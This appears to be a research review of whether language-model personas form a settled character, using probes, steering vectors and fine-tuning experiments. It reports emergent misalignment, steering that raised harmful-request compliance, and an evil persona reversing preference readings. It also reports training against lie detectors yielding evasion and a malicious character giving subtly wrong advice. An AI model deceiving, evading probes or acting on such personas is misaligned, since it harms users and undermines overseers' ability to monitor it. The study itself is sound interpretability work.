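One model's apparent resistance to becoming misaligned again turned out to be an artefact of answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. Only 40 good examples were needed to restore the model's behaviour, and the second round of bad advice hardly affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model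 misaligned again.

Training easily changes the character that the model uses by default, but the underlying representation seems harder to remove. Nadaf tried to erase the directions for reckless and cautious speakers by editing the model's weights. Adding the directions to the activations brought misalignment back at the same strength as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model, about 97 percent of the result lay in the space that the edit was meant to clear.

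A character representation can affect many behaviours and still be easy to change, so its centrality and stability need separate scores. Stability under training should be measured by how much new data it takes to change the model's usual character.

A model could have a settled character and still score low for stability under training. A settled character has to persist across contexts, but fine-tuning changes the weights that produce it. A comparable change to the brain might alter even a person of firm character. Still, a character that 100 examples could overturn would be settled only in a weak sense. The score would also depend on which part of the character researchers try to change. Training on 100 stories made GPT-4.1 give harmful advice to some users who insulted it, but not to users who stayed polite.

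## Whether the character reaches preferences and beliefs

A representation can change many of a model's behaviours without changing the model's preferences or beliefs, just as an actor can play a miser without being greedy. If one settled character organises a chat model's behaviour, it should affect what the model chooses and which claims it relies on, as well as how it talks. The causal centrality of a representation therefore depends on whether it affects preferences and beliefs, as well as on how many behaviours it affects.

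### Measuring preferences through choices

A model's statements about what it likes are poor evidence that the character reaches its preferences, because the character may affect only how the model talks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used the model's choices instead. They looked for an evaluative representation, which encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context, as opposed to a descriptive one, which encodes what the thing is like. For example, thinking of ice cream as good is evaluative, while thinking of it as cold is descriptive.

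They studied Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B in five steps:

1. They collected 6,000 tasks from public datasets, including ordinary chat requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests.
2. They showed the model two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose one to complete.
3. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more the model prefers the task.
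4. They trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the residual stream at the end of the prompt.
5. They tested the probe on tasks it had not seen, using utilities from a separate round of choices.

The third step uses a Thurstonian model, which assumes that a task's appeal varies a little from one occasion to the next, with average μ and spread σ. The probability of choosing task i over task j is then

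P = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have utilities of 1.5 and 0.5 and both have a spread of 0.7, the model should choose the first about 84 percent of the time. Equal utilities give 50 percent.

The probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations on that topic were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe could predict the utilities fairly well just from the type of task, such as a poem or a request for malware, so they trained a second probe on embeddings from a separate text encoder. It predicted the utilities less accurately.

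The preference vector is the direction that the first probe uses. The probe's readings followed even small changes in what the model preferred. In one test, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography that differed between versions in only one sentence, such as whether the character found talks about AI fascinating or dull. In Gemma, the probe ranked the task matching that sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

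### Steering the choice

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, at layer 23 of Gemma. As they raised the strength from −0.06 to 0.06 of the activations' usual length, the probability that Gemma chose the task they added the vector to rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. This worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and a random direction had no effect. Steering only one task had roughly half the effect. The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory.

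The vector also affects behaviour that involves no choice between tasks. Adding it at every token raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent, while subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless requests. Another test used long business prompts containing an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, along with versions that replaced the problem with a routine detail. Without steering, Gemma never raised an ethical concern about the routine versions. Subtracting the vector from the tokens of the routine detail made it raise one 49 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when the vector was subtracted from a neutral passage of similar length.

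Two results limit the conclusions. Removing the preference vector from Gemma's activations left the model's choice unchanged in 98 to 99 percent of pairs, and removing a random direction changed more choices. The vector can therefore control choices, but the model can make the same choices without it. In Qwen, the probe predicted utilities better than in Gemma, yet steering changed the choice probability by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, although the Qwen test covered only ten pairs.

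### Preferences under an evil persona

If a persona changes only how a model talks, the preference vector should give a harmful task the same low score under every persona. The researchers tested this with 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. They supplied a reply fulfilling each request, read the probe at the end of the reply, and subtracted the harmless score from the harmful one.

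| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With no persona prompt, the scores from Gemma's activations were higher for the harmless tasks than for the harmful ones. When the prompt described the model as Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty, the harmful tasks scored higher. The text encoder's scores for the same conversations did not reverse, so the wording alone probably does not explain the reversal in Gemma. The encoder's scores can reverse, as they did for true and false statements when the prompt told the model to lie. But the Kross prompt did narrow the encoder's gap between harmful and harmless tasks, so the wording may explain part of the change.

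The evil persona cleanly reversed the difference only in Gemma, at the end of the assistant's reply. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, it only moved the difference closer to zero. There is therefore good evidence that a persona prompt changes how a model evaluates tasks, but weaker evidence that it can reverse the evaluation.

### Shared machinery

The direction that the researchers found using the assistant's choices also tracked the evil persona's preferences. This suggests that the two personas share some of the machinery for representing preferences.

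To test this more widely, Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of the default assistant and six prompted personas: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil persona and Aura, the supposedly conscious chatbot. If the assistant's probe detected only what the assistant likes, it could predict another persona's preferences only as far as the two had similar tastes. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. But when the researchers applied the assistant's probe to activations recorded under the evil persona, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. In all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another's preferences, the probe predicted those preferences better than the similarity of the two personas' tastes would. Steering with the assistant's vector also moved the six personas' choices, from about 0.05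 to 0.95 on average.

The researchers trained the probe without any persona prompt, and steering could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, which goes against its instructions. Both findings are evidence against the view that the vector represents obedience to the persona prompt.

The sharing is only partial. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Results also differ when the persona is created by training instead of a prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the ordinary chat model predicted the preferences of all eleven characters made with Open Character Training better than similarity of tastes did. In Qwen 3.5 122B, transfer between the assistant and a sadist created by fine-tuning was close to zero in both directions (−0.10 and +0.05). Fine-tuning may have given the sadist partly separate machinery, or larger models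 may keep personas more separate in general. The Qwen experiment changed both the model and the method, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

### No preference common to every persona

Probes trained on different personas might all be biased toward the same underlying preferences if the network had goals of its own, as in the shoggoth view, or if the assistant kept its preferences while playing other roles.

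Gilg and colleagues looked for this in the probes' errors. They applied each persona's probe to the other personas, accounted for the preferences of the persona being played, and compared what remained of the predictions with other personas' preferences. The remainder had a correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on, compared with 0.29 for the assistant's. After they accounted for the training persona too, what remained was closest to the mathematician's preferences, followed by the assistant's, which were about level with Aura's and the strategist's.

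So in Gemma the assistant's preferences have no special influence on those of other roles. Danilov and colleagues found that played characters keep many of the assistant's features. The two results are in some tension, unless the characters mainly keep the assistant's manner, such as comforting the user, and not its values. The Gemma result doesn't rule out a hidden agent, because the researchers compared the errors with the preferences of only seven personas. They could have missed preferences unlike any of these, or ones that matter only in rare situations.

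### What a role changes about belief

Beliefs respond differently. Sturgeon and colleagues, whose historical role-players defended few outdated claims, also measured how far each kind of training moved a model's representation of truth. They wrote two sets of false statements on similar topics for each of 15 personas, including Darwin and Marie Curie. The persona would have believed the first set (for Darwin, it included the claim that an invisible aether transmits light) and rejected the second.

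They then scored the statements with a truth probe, calibrated so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a role, claims that the persona would have believed scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. True statements that people of the period already accepted scored 0.86.

Two behavioural tests accompanied the probe. In one, the model made a false claim and the user replied that many experts disagreed. In the other, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For comparison, the researchers also tested a model with emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on harmful medical advice. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

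| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a historical role | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Misaligned fine-tuning | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training trains a model on a written description of a character and then on the model's reflections about itself. This training also made models deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play selects a persona, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview.

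Role-play and misalignment do differ, but the table exaggerates the gap between misalignment and deep character training. The shift of 0.28 is the average for the two kinds of statement that moved most, denial of historical atrocities and praise for their perpetrators. Across all 13 kinds tested, the average is about 0.11, close to the figure for Open Character Training. The 56 percent covers all 13 kinds, including plain factual errors, which the misaligned models also defended at high rates. That looks partly like a general tendency to defend earlier statements, but this can't be the only reason, because the misaligned Llama defended just 35 percent of the true statements it had made.

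The amount of training does not explain the difference from role-play either. The misaligned model and a model trained to play Ada Lovelace each had 7,049 training examples and the same training settings, but the misaligned model defended 46 percent of its false claims, while the Lovelace model defended 3 percent.

Sturgeon and colleagues also report that misaligned training rotated the direction for truth, leaving a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original, whereas role-play left it at about 0.97 at a different layer. At the layer where misaligned training gave 0.58, role-play gave 0.82 and Open Character Training gave 0.40. Open Character Training therefore rotates the direction too, and deep training of either kind seems to reorganise how the model represents truth.

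### Can a truth probe be trusted during role-play?

In these measurements, each statement was in the user's turn, so the model was not asserting it when probed. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used answers that models had written themselves in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They told three models to play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly. They then placed the assistant's true answer and the character's false one after the same character prompt, so that a probe could not use the prompt to tell the two answers apart.

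Many existing probes failed. One ranked 90 percent of true–false pairs correctly when the prompts in each pair differed, but only 33 percent when they were the same, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is probably because such probes partly detect whether a reply follows instructions. In one test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probes scored a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. In Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the existing probes tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful.

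Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included questions where the instructions required a false answer. It ranked 97.6 percent of pairs correctly in Llama under the shared character prompts. So when Llama outputs the claim that the Earth is flat, its activations still contain the information that the claim is false. This supports the conclusion that ordinary role-play is shallow, but it does not show that the model uses the information. An older truth probe, similar to the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, ranked only 61 percent of pairs correctly, which raises doubt about the 0.05 shift.

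In Gemma 3 27B, the preference vector by default scores true statements 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones, but the gap becomes −1.84 when the prompt describes the model as a compulsive liar. The new probe for default belief, by contrast, kept working in the same model under prompts for characters who reject facts. Gemma therefore seems to represent both what is true and what its current character favours, and a role readily changes only the second. Long conversations may have a deeper effect, since Lampinen and colleagues saw even a robust factuality probe reverse on the topics under discussion.

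Von Klinski and colleagues define the belief that persists as the default assistant's, but it may not be specific to the assistant. Du and colleagues found that a truth probe from a base model works almost as well on the chat model made from it, so the representation existed before the assistant did. What persists could be knowledge that every persona uses.

### When words and choices come apart

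A persona can also change what a model says about itself without a matching change in behavior. Sun and Zhang's forgiveness steering made a model sound more forgiving but act less so, and they saw the same reversal in a game about costly punishment and another about choosing partners. In their Apology Game, the model has caused another player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay back. Steering toward altruism tripled the judge's altruism ratings of the model's words but raised the amount offered by only half.

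Prompts can have the same limitation. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told 12 chat models to be agreeable, gave them a personality questionnaire, and tested whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma when they saw it again with a conflicting view from the user. They then measured how well each result predicted whether a model had received the agreeable prompt. The coefficient was 3.95 for the questionnaire and 0.03 for the dilemma test, which is indistinguishable from zero. Prompts for self-control also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game.

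Without these prompts, the models' descriptions of themselves were also poor guides to their behaviour. About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, matching the human direction for 82 percent of its links. Post-training had made the questionnaire answers much more consistent, so a consistent self-description is not evidence of a deep character.

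Links between traits and behaviour in people may be the wrong standard for a chat model, since an assistant can be warm without giving up its view of a moral dilemma. Persona prompts can also change choices, as the work on preferences showed, but those prompts described in detail which tasks the character enjoyed, and the choices were between such tasks. Han and colleagues gave only a few adjectives and tested behaviour that the prompt never mentioned. A settled character should affect this kind of behaviour, because nobody can list in advance every situation in which honesty or patience matters.

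### Owner of values or setting of common machinery

Beckmann and Butlin offer two ideas about how a persona relates to its values. The first is that the values belong to the persona. A model as a whole behaves too inconsistently to be credited with one set of values, but the assistant may have beliefs, values and traits that are broadly coherent and recur across conversations. The second, which they raise as a hypothesis, is that personas mostly use the same circuits, and that persona vectors adjust how those circuits operate. Sharing circuits would let a network of limited size represent more characters.

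The two ideas are compatible, since two companies can use the same accounting software and have quite different budgets. But if each is taken as a full account of what a persona is, they lead to different expectations about a consolidated model:

| | Persona as owner | Persona as setting |
|---|---|---|
| What consolidation means | The assistant's values have a lasting representation of their own | The common machinery reliably returns to the assistant's setting |
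| Preferences while the model plays a villain | The assistant's remain readable beneath the villain's | The villain's replace the assistant's for as long as the role lasts |
| A preference probe from the assistant, applied to another persona | Mostly detects what the assistant likes | Detects what the other persona likes |

For prompted personas in Gemma, both the preference results and open-ended steering support the setting reading. Adding the preference vector under the evil prompt raised a judge's rating of how evil the replies were from 3.14 to 4.9, while under the default assistant the rating stayed near the minimum of 1. The same vector strengthened whatever the current character favoured. The owner reading better fits the fine-tuned sadist and the deeply trained characters that defended their beliefs and reasoned from them.

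If the setting reading is right, how deep a persona reaches is weak evidence by itself that the persona is consolidated. A one-paragraph prompt was enough to make the evil persona reach Gemma's preferences, and that persona was presumably not settled. Better evidence would be how reliably the assistant's preferences return and how much pressure it takes to change them.

On the owner reading, some of the assistant's values should remain active even during a hostile role. There was no sign of this in the preference vector, but there was in Gemma's behaviour. Without steering, Gemma under the evil prompt complied with none of the harmful requests in the open-ended test. When asked what makes a meaningful life, it declined to play a sadist and spoke of empathy and contribution. This behaviour could come from the assistant's character persisting during the role, or only from a trained refusal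 that the role had not disabled.

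## Testing for a settled character inside a model

Steering can show that a direction changes what a model does, but not that the model uses the direction when nobody is steering, or that no other direction would have had the same effect. A test for a settled character has to deal with both problems, because it relies on changing the character's representation and observing the effect on the model's behaviour.

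### What steering cannot prove

Barez and colleagues describe steering as a causal test of what a probe has found. Venkatesh and Kurapath argued in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (February 2026) that such a test can never single out one direction, because many different vectors fit the same observations.

Suppose an activation has only two entries, and the later layers add them to get a politeness score, s = h₁ + h₂. For h = (1, 2), the score is 3. Adding v = (1, 1) gives (2, 3) and a score of 5. Adding w = (3, −1) instead gives (4, 1), also a score of 5. The two vectors differ by (2, −2), which doesn't change the score because its entries sum to zero. Adding any multiple of (2, −2) to v therefore gives another vector that steers equally well. The cosine similarity of v and w is only 0.45, but adding each to the activation and measuring the score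 can't show which one represents politeness.

The proof generalises this example. A small push αv changes the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens, by about αJv. The matrix J records how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect.

A real model has more logits than activation entries, so every direction could have at least a slight effect on the logits. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect after one prompt may matter after another. In practice, the argument holds only if many directions have almost no effect across many prompts.

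Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They computed vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, each from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then steered with each vector alone and with the vector plus a random direction at right angles to it, and used separate classifiers to score the text for the trait. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d over ten random directions was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

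They also compared each vector with an alternative computed as the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarities between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, yet their scores differed by only 0.19. This is striking, but two vectors that barely affected the text would also have similar scores.

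Adding a random vector of the same length as the original moved Qwen's logits 85 to 105 percent as far as the steering had, and Llama's 54 to 84 percent as far. The outputs were therefore not the same, even where the classifiers detected little difference.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the vector with a random one moved the logits further than adding a direction to it, which moved them only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far. But replacement also removes the original vector, so the two steered activations are about √2 times as far apart. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of about 0.71, and Qwen's five ratios are all between 0.67 and 0.73. Only Llama's ratios, most of which are clearly lower, suggest that the added directions mattered less than others. In a further test, the gap in trait scores reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness,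 which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

The experiments are weaker than the proof, but it remains true that a change in behaviour under steering does not reveal which direction the model itself uses. Researchers can distinguish v from w in the example by removing each direction instead of adding it. Removal subtracts only the activation's existing component along the direction, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same amount. Subtracting the projection onto v turns (1, 2) into (−0.5, 0.5), and the score falls from 3 to 0. Subtracting the projection onto w turns it into (0.7, 2.1), and the score falls only to 2.8.

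### A control handle and a variable the model uses

Steering along a direction can reliably change a model's output even if the model doesn't use that direction in its ordinary computation. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering vector as a control handle, which shows that the output changes with the strength of the steering. To claim that the model "represents honesty" is to go further and claim that some internal variable carries honesty when the model runs without steering. The vector might instead mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that ordinary text never triggers.

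Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims about model internals in 50 papers. By their count, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For steering, they want evidence that the vector works on new kinds of text, doesn't change unrelated behaviour, and combines predictably with other interventions. They also distinguish sufficiency from necessity. If adding a direction makes a model honest, the direction is sufficient for honesty but may not be necessary, because the model may have other ways to produce the same behaviour.

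Conversely, a direction can be readable from a model's activations but of little use for steering its behavior. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a direction in a Gemma model that distinguishes final gambling results from ones that exist only on paper. Across prompts, higher readings along this direction went with larger bets. But pushing the activations one way along it and then the other did not raise and lower the bets, as it should have if the direction controlled risk-taking. The median change in bet size was zero at every positive strength.

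### A procedure for training checkpoints

The four conditions for consolidation were that the representation be readable, stable, causally central, and measured without using output variety. Testing for them at a series of checkpoints from one training run could show whether and when training produces a settled character. No published study appears to have done all of this. The closest precedent is Moskvoretskii and colleagues' work on trait vectors from pre-training checkpoints.

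For honesty, the procedure at each checkpoint could be:

1. Extract the direction in several ways, such as from system prompts, from stories about honest and dishonest people, and with a trained probe.
2. In contexts that played no part in the extraction, check whether the direction separates honest replies from deceptive ones, and where the model's default replies fall.
3. Add the direction, subtract it and remove it, each time scoring a dozen behaviours that involve honesty and a few, such as arithmetic, that do not.
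4. Swap the readings along the direction with those of another training run that started from the same base model.
5. Repeat the interventions with random directions and the refusal direction, and repeat the readings with a text-only baseline.
6. Measure the variety of the model's replies and report it separately.

Different extraction methods rarely give the same vector, and they do not have to. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that seven kinds of training prompt produced seven different directions, but the directions tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Whether vectors have similar effects is therefore more informative than whether their cosine similarity is high.

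*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) is a good example of how to run the comparison. In Llama 3.1 70B, it compares a difference of averages, a version adjusted for how much each entry normally varies, a probe, a random direction and a direction computed after shuffling the labels. Each gets one score for separating the examples and another for steering. Shuffling the labels is a useful control because it shows what the extraction method produces when there is nothing to find.

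Comparing checkpoints also requires a common scale, because the typical length of activations changes during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with

h + cμv / ‖v‖

where μ is the average length of the activations in the model they were steering. A coefficient of c = 0.1 then always means a push of one tenth of the usual length. The content of a trait can change too. In their evil examples, cruelty for pleasure became more common early in pre-training, so the vector kept its name while its meaning shifted.

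The swap in step 4 replaces one run's reading with the other's. If h and g are the two runs' activations on the same text and v has length 1, the new activation is

h − (h · v)v + (g · v)v

Suppose the reading is 2.0 in the receiving run and 5.0 in the honest one. The swap adds 3v, exactly the difference between the two readings, so it avoids the large additions that can produce behaviour by unnatural means. Both runs need to use the same base model. Venkatesh and Kurapath show that multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix A and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but the direction v becomes Av. Networks with separate pre-training may differ in a similar way, so the same list of numbers could mean different things in each.

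Random directions need to be as long as the real one, and researchers should test them in every model. *Angular Steering* (2025), which describes steering by rotating activations within a plane, reports that random planes had little or no effect in five of six models. In the sixth, a study without this control could have mistaken the effect of an ordinary disturbance for that of a meaningful direction. The refusal direction is a useful control because many tests of honesty give the model a chance to refuse. If removing it changes the same behaviours, the supposed character may be little more than a mechanism for refusing. The text-only baseline, like the text encoder in the work on preferences, shows how much of a reading comes from the words alone.

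Step 6 should also cover variety inside the model. Costa and Vicente gave versions of Qwen3 1,000 persona prompts and measured how many directions the resulting activations spread over, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Four equal variances give 4, while shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent give about 1.1. After training on insecure code, the ratio at the final layer was 10.5 percent below the original model's, a drop about 7 points larger than after training on secure code. The roles had become more alike internally, at least near the output. But this does not show that one character had come to organise them, and these models had in fact become less consistent at playing a role. A narrow internal range is no better as evidence of consolidation than a narrow range of replies.

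### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, the three models described earlier come from three training runs on the same base model. All three refuse to help with deception, but model A uses a template, model B's sampling has narrowed, and model C has an honest character. Researchers test an honesty direction on 12 behaviours, three of which are refusals. The invented readings below are from the end of post-training unless the row is labelled otherwise.

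| Reading | A: templated | B: collapsed | C: consolidated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive replies told apart from activations | 88% | 87% | 90% |
| The same from the text alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| New contexts where the default reading is on the honest side | 55% | 58% | 95% |
| Behaviours less honest after removal, at the start of post-training | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Behaviours less honest after removal, at the end | 2 | 1 | 9 |
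| Behaviours less honest after removing a random direction (average) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Behaviours less honest after removing the refusal direction | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Behaviours more honest in a run without the character, after the swap | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Effective number of replies | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

All three models pass the first test by a wide margin over the text alone. A base model can already represent honesty, so this result is expected, and a successful probe is weak evidence of consolidation. The default readings are more informative because only model C's are consistently on the honest side.

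Removing the direction changes one behaviour in model A, none in model B and eight in model C, after subtracting the effect of random directions. If random directions change one of the 12 behaviours on average, and the behaviours are independent, three or more would change by chance about 7 percent of the time. A count of three would therefore be weak evidence, but model C's count of nine before subtraction is very unlikely to be chance. At least six of those nine behaviours are not refusals, so a direction that only controls refusal cannot explain the result. Removing the direction had little effect at the start of post-training, which suggests that model C came to rely on it during that phase.

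Researchers should report the last row separately because it would group models B and C together. Real readings would be less clear-cut, so researchers should choose the behaviours and thresholds before seeing the results.

### Telling a model to break character

A simpler approach is the break-character test from *Open Character Training* (November 2025). The test covered 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Training began with about ten first-person statements describing each character. The model learned to prefer a teacher model's in-character replies to its own ordinary ones. It then trained on 12,000 texts in which it had reflected on itself or talked with a copy of itself.

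To test the result, the researchers added each of eight instructions to the same 500 prompts. Some appealed to the model's identity, such as "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." Others asked for a neutral style or told the model not to role-play. On average, the classifier recognised characters produced by the full training more easily than those produced by the first training stage alone, by steering or by a system prompt.

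In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it makes no mistakes, was 0.95 for Llama after full training and 0.79 after the first stage alone. So reflection on the character seems to have helped the model return to it even when the original model had written the first reply.

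The researchers also tested which traits the models preferred. They offered each model two traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one and not reveal which, and had a judge model guess the choice from the reply. After training on the loving character, the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also chose traits opposed to the character less often, although its description mentioned only desirable traits. These results are better evidence of a general change than a recognisable style is, but most of the traits concern manner, and the test does not show whether one internal representation underlies the choices.

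A model can do well on the break-character test without having a trained character. In Llama and Gemma, steering alone made characters fairly robust to the test's instructions, because an external program kept adding the vector whatever the user asked. A settled character can also do badly on the test because it is cooperative. For example, one instruction is to respond in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and a poetic character with firm values might reasonably comply. The test also doesn't apply directly to the default assistant, because the researchers expect a character that breaks to reply like a generic assistant.

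Internal tests could catch some of these errors. If a sarcastic model turned neutral on request while its honesty reading stayed the same, and removing the honesty direction still made it deceptive, the sarcasm was superficial and the honesty was deeper. Behavioural tests catch other failures, and they don't require access to the model's weights or a correct guess about where the character is represented. They can also expose a character that looks central in every context the researchers measured but changes in response to a single sentence they had not thought to include. Recording activations while giving the eight instructions would combine the two approaches with little extra work.

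### Where the criterion can fail

A character may be spread over many directions. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) trained a classifier to detect whether a prompt contained a persona instruction, removed the direction it used, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until the classifier did little better than guessing, which took 22 directions for the instruction to refuse. They then strengthened or weakened all of a persona's directions together. For an instruction to use emojis, this raised Llama 3 8B's score by 71 percent, compared with 30 percent when they used a single difference of averages.

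The advantage did not hold for suppressing refusals in Llama, where the single direction worked better. A classifier could find twenty-two directions, but the model may use far fewer. A nonlinear classifier could still detect the persona after the procedure, so the separation was incomplete. The six personas were short, explicit instructions, and a character such as model C's might be spread more widely.

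Testing only one direction could miss a settled character. Comparing checkpoints by cosine similarity could also mislead. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that ordinary cosine similarity can miss persona information held in a small set of directions. Researchers could compare and remove whole sets of directions instead. They would then need random sets of the same size as controls, because removing several directions does more damage than removing one.

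The way researchers produce a persona also matters. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, found that the same persona can behave differently when prompted and when steered, even at matched strength. Personas produced by fine-tuning may differ too. In the work on preferences, the assistant's preference probe transferred to prompted personas but hardly at all to a sadist persona fine-tuned into a larger model. A direction extracted from prompted honesty might therefore miss an honest character that training had built differently. To reduce that risk, researchers should also extract a direction by comparing the model's ordinary replies before and after training, without a persona prompt. That direction will also pick up every other change from training, so it needs the same checks on unseen contexts.

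A measure can lose its meaning once developers train a model to score well on it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, used a steering vector inside reinforcement learning. They had the model write replies under pushes of different strengths β, such as −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and gave each reply

reward = task reward + αβ

With α = 1, a correct reply would earn 1.3 under the strongest positive push and 0.7 under the strongest negative one. The training updated the model without steering, so the model learned to write as though the vector were there. In tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the training improved control over properties such as length and expressed confidence without reducing accuracy.

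Training with an honesty vector can be a useful way to shape behaviour, but the model's agreement with that vector would then no longer be independent evidence of an honest character, because the training had selected for it. If training rewards a probe's reading directly, the model may also learn to satisfy the probe while behaving as before. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work by Cundy and Gleave in which training with lie detectors produced either real honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. Developers can partly guard against these problems by keeping some extraction methods and some of the tested behaviours out of training, and by extracting new directions afterwards.

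Finally, a settled character can be a bad one. The malicious character in *Open Character Training* gives advice that seems helpful but is meant to cause harm or confusion. After this training, Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 67 to 54 percent, perhaps because the character calls for subtly wrong answers. Such a character could meet all four conditions, since its representation might be readable, stable and central, and removing it would improve many behaviours. The criterion measures only how settled a character is, so a high score is reassuring only if separate tests show that the character is honest and considerate. A high score for a malicious model would be a warning, because the harm could appear in situations that nobody had tested.
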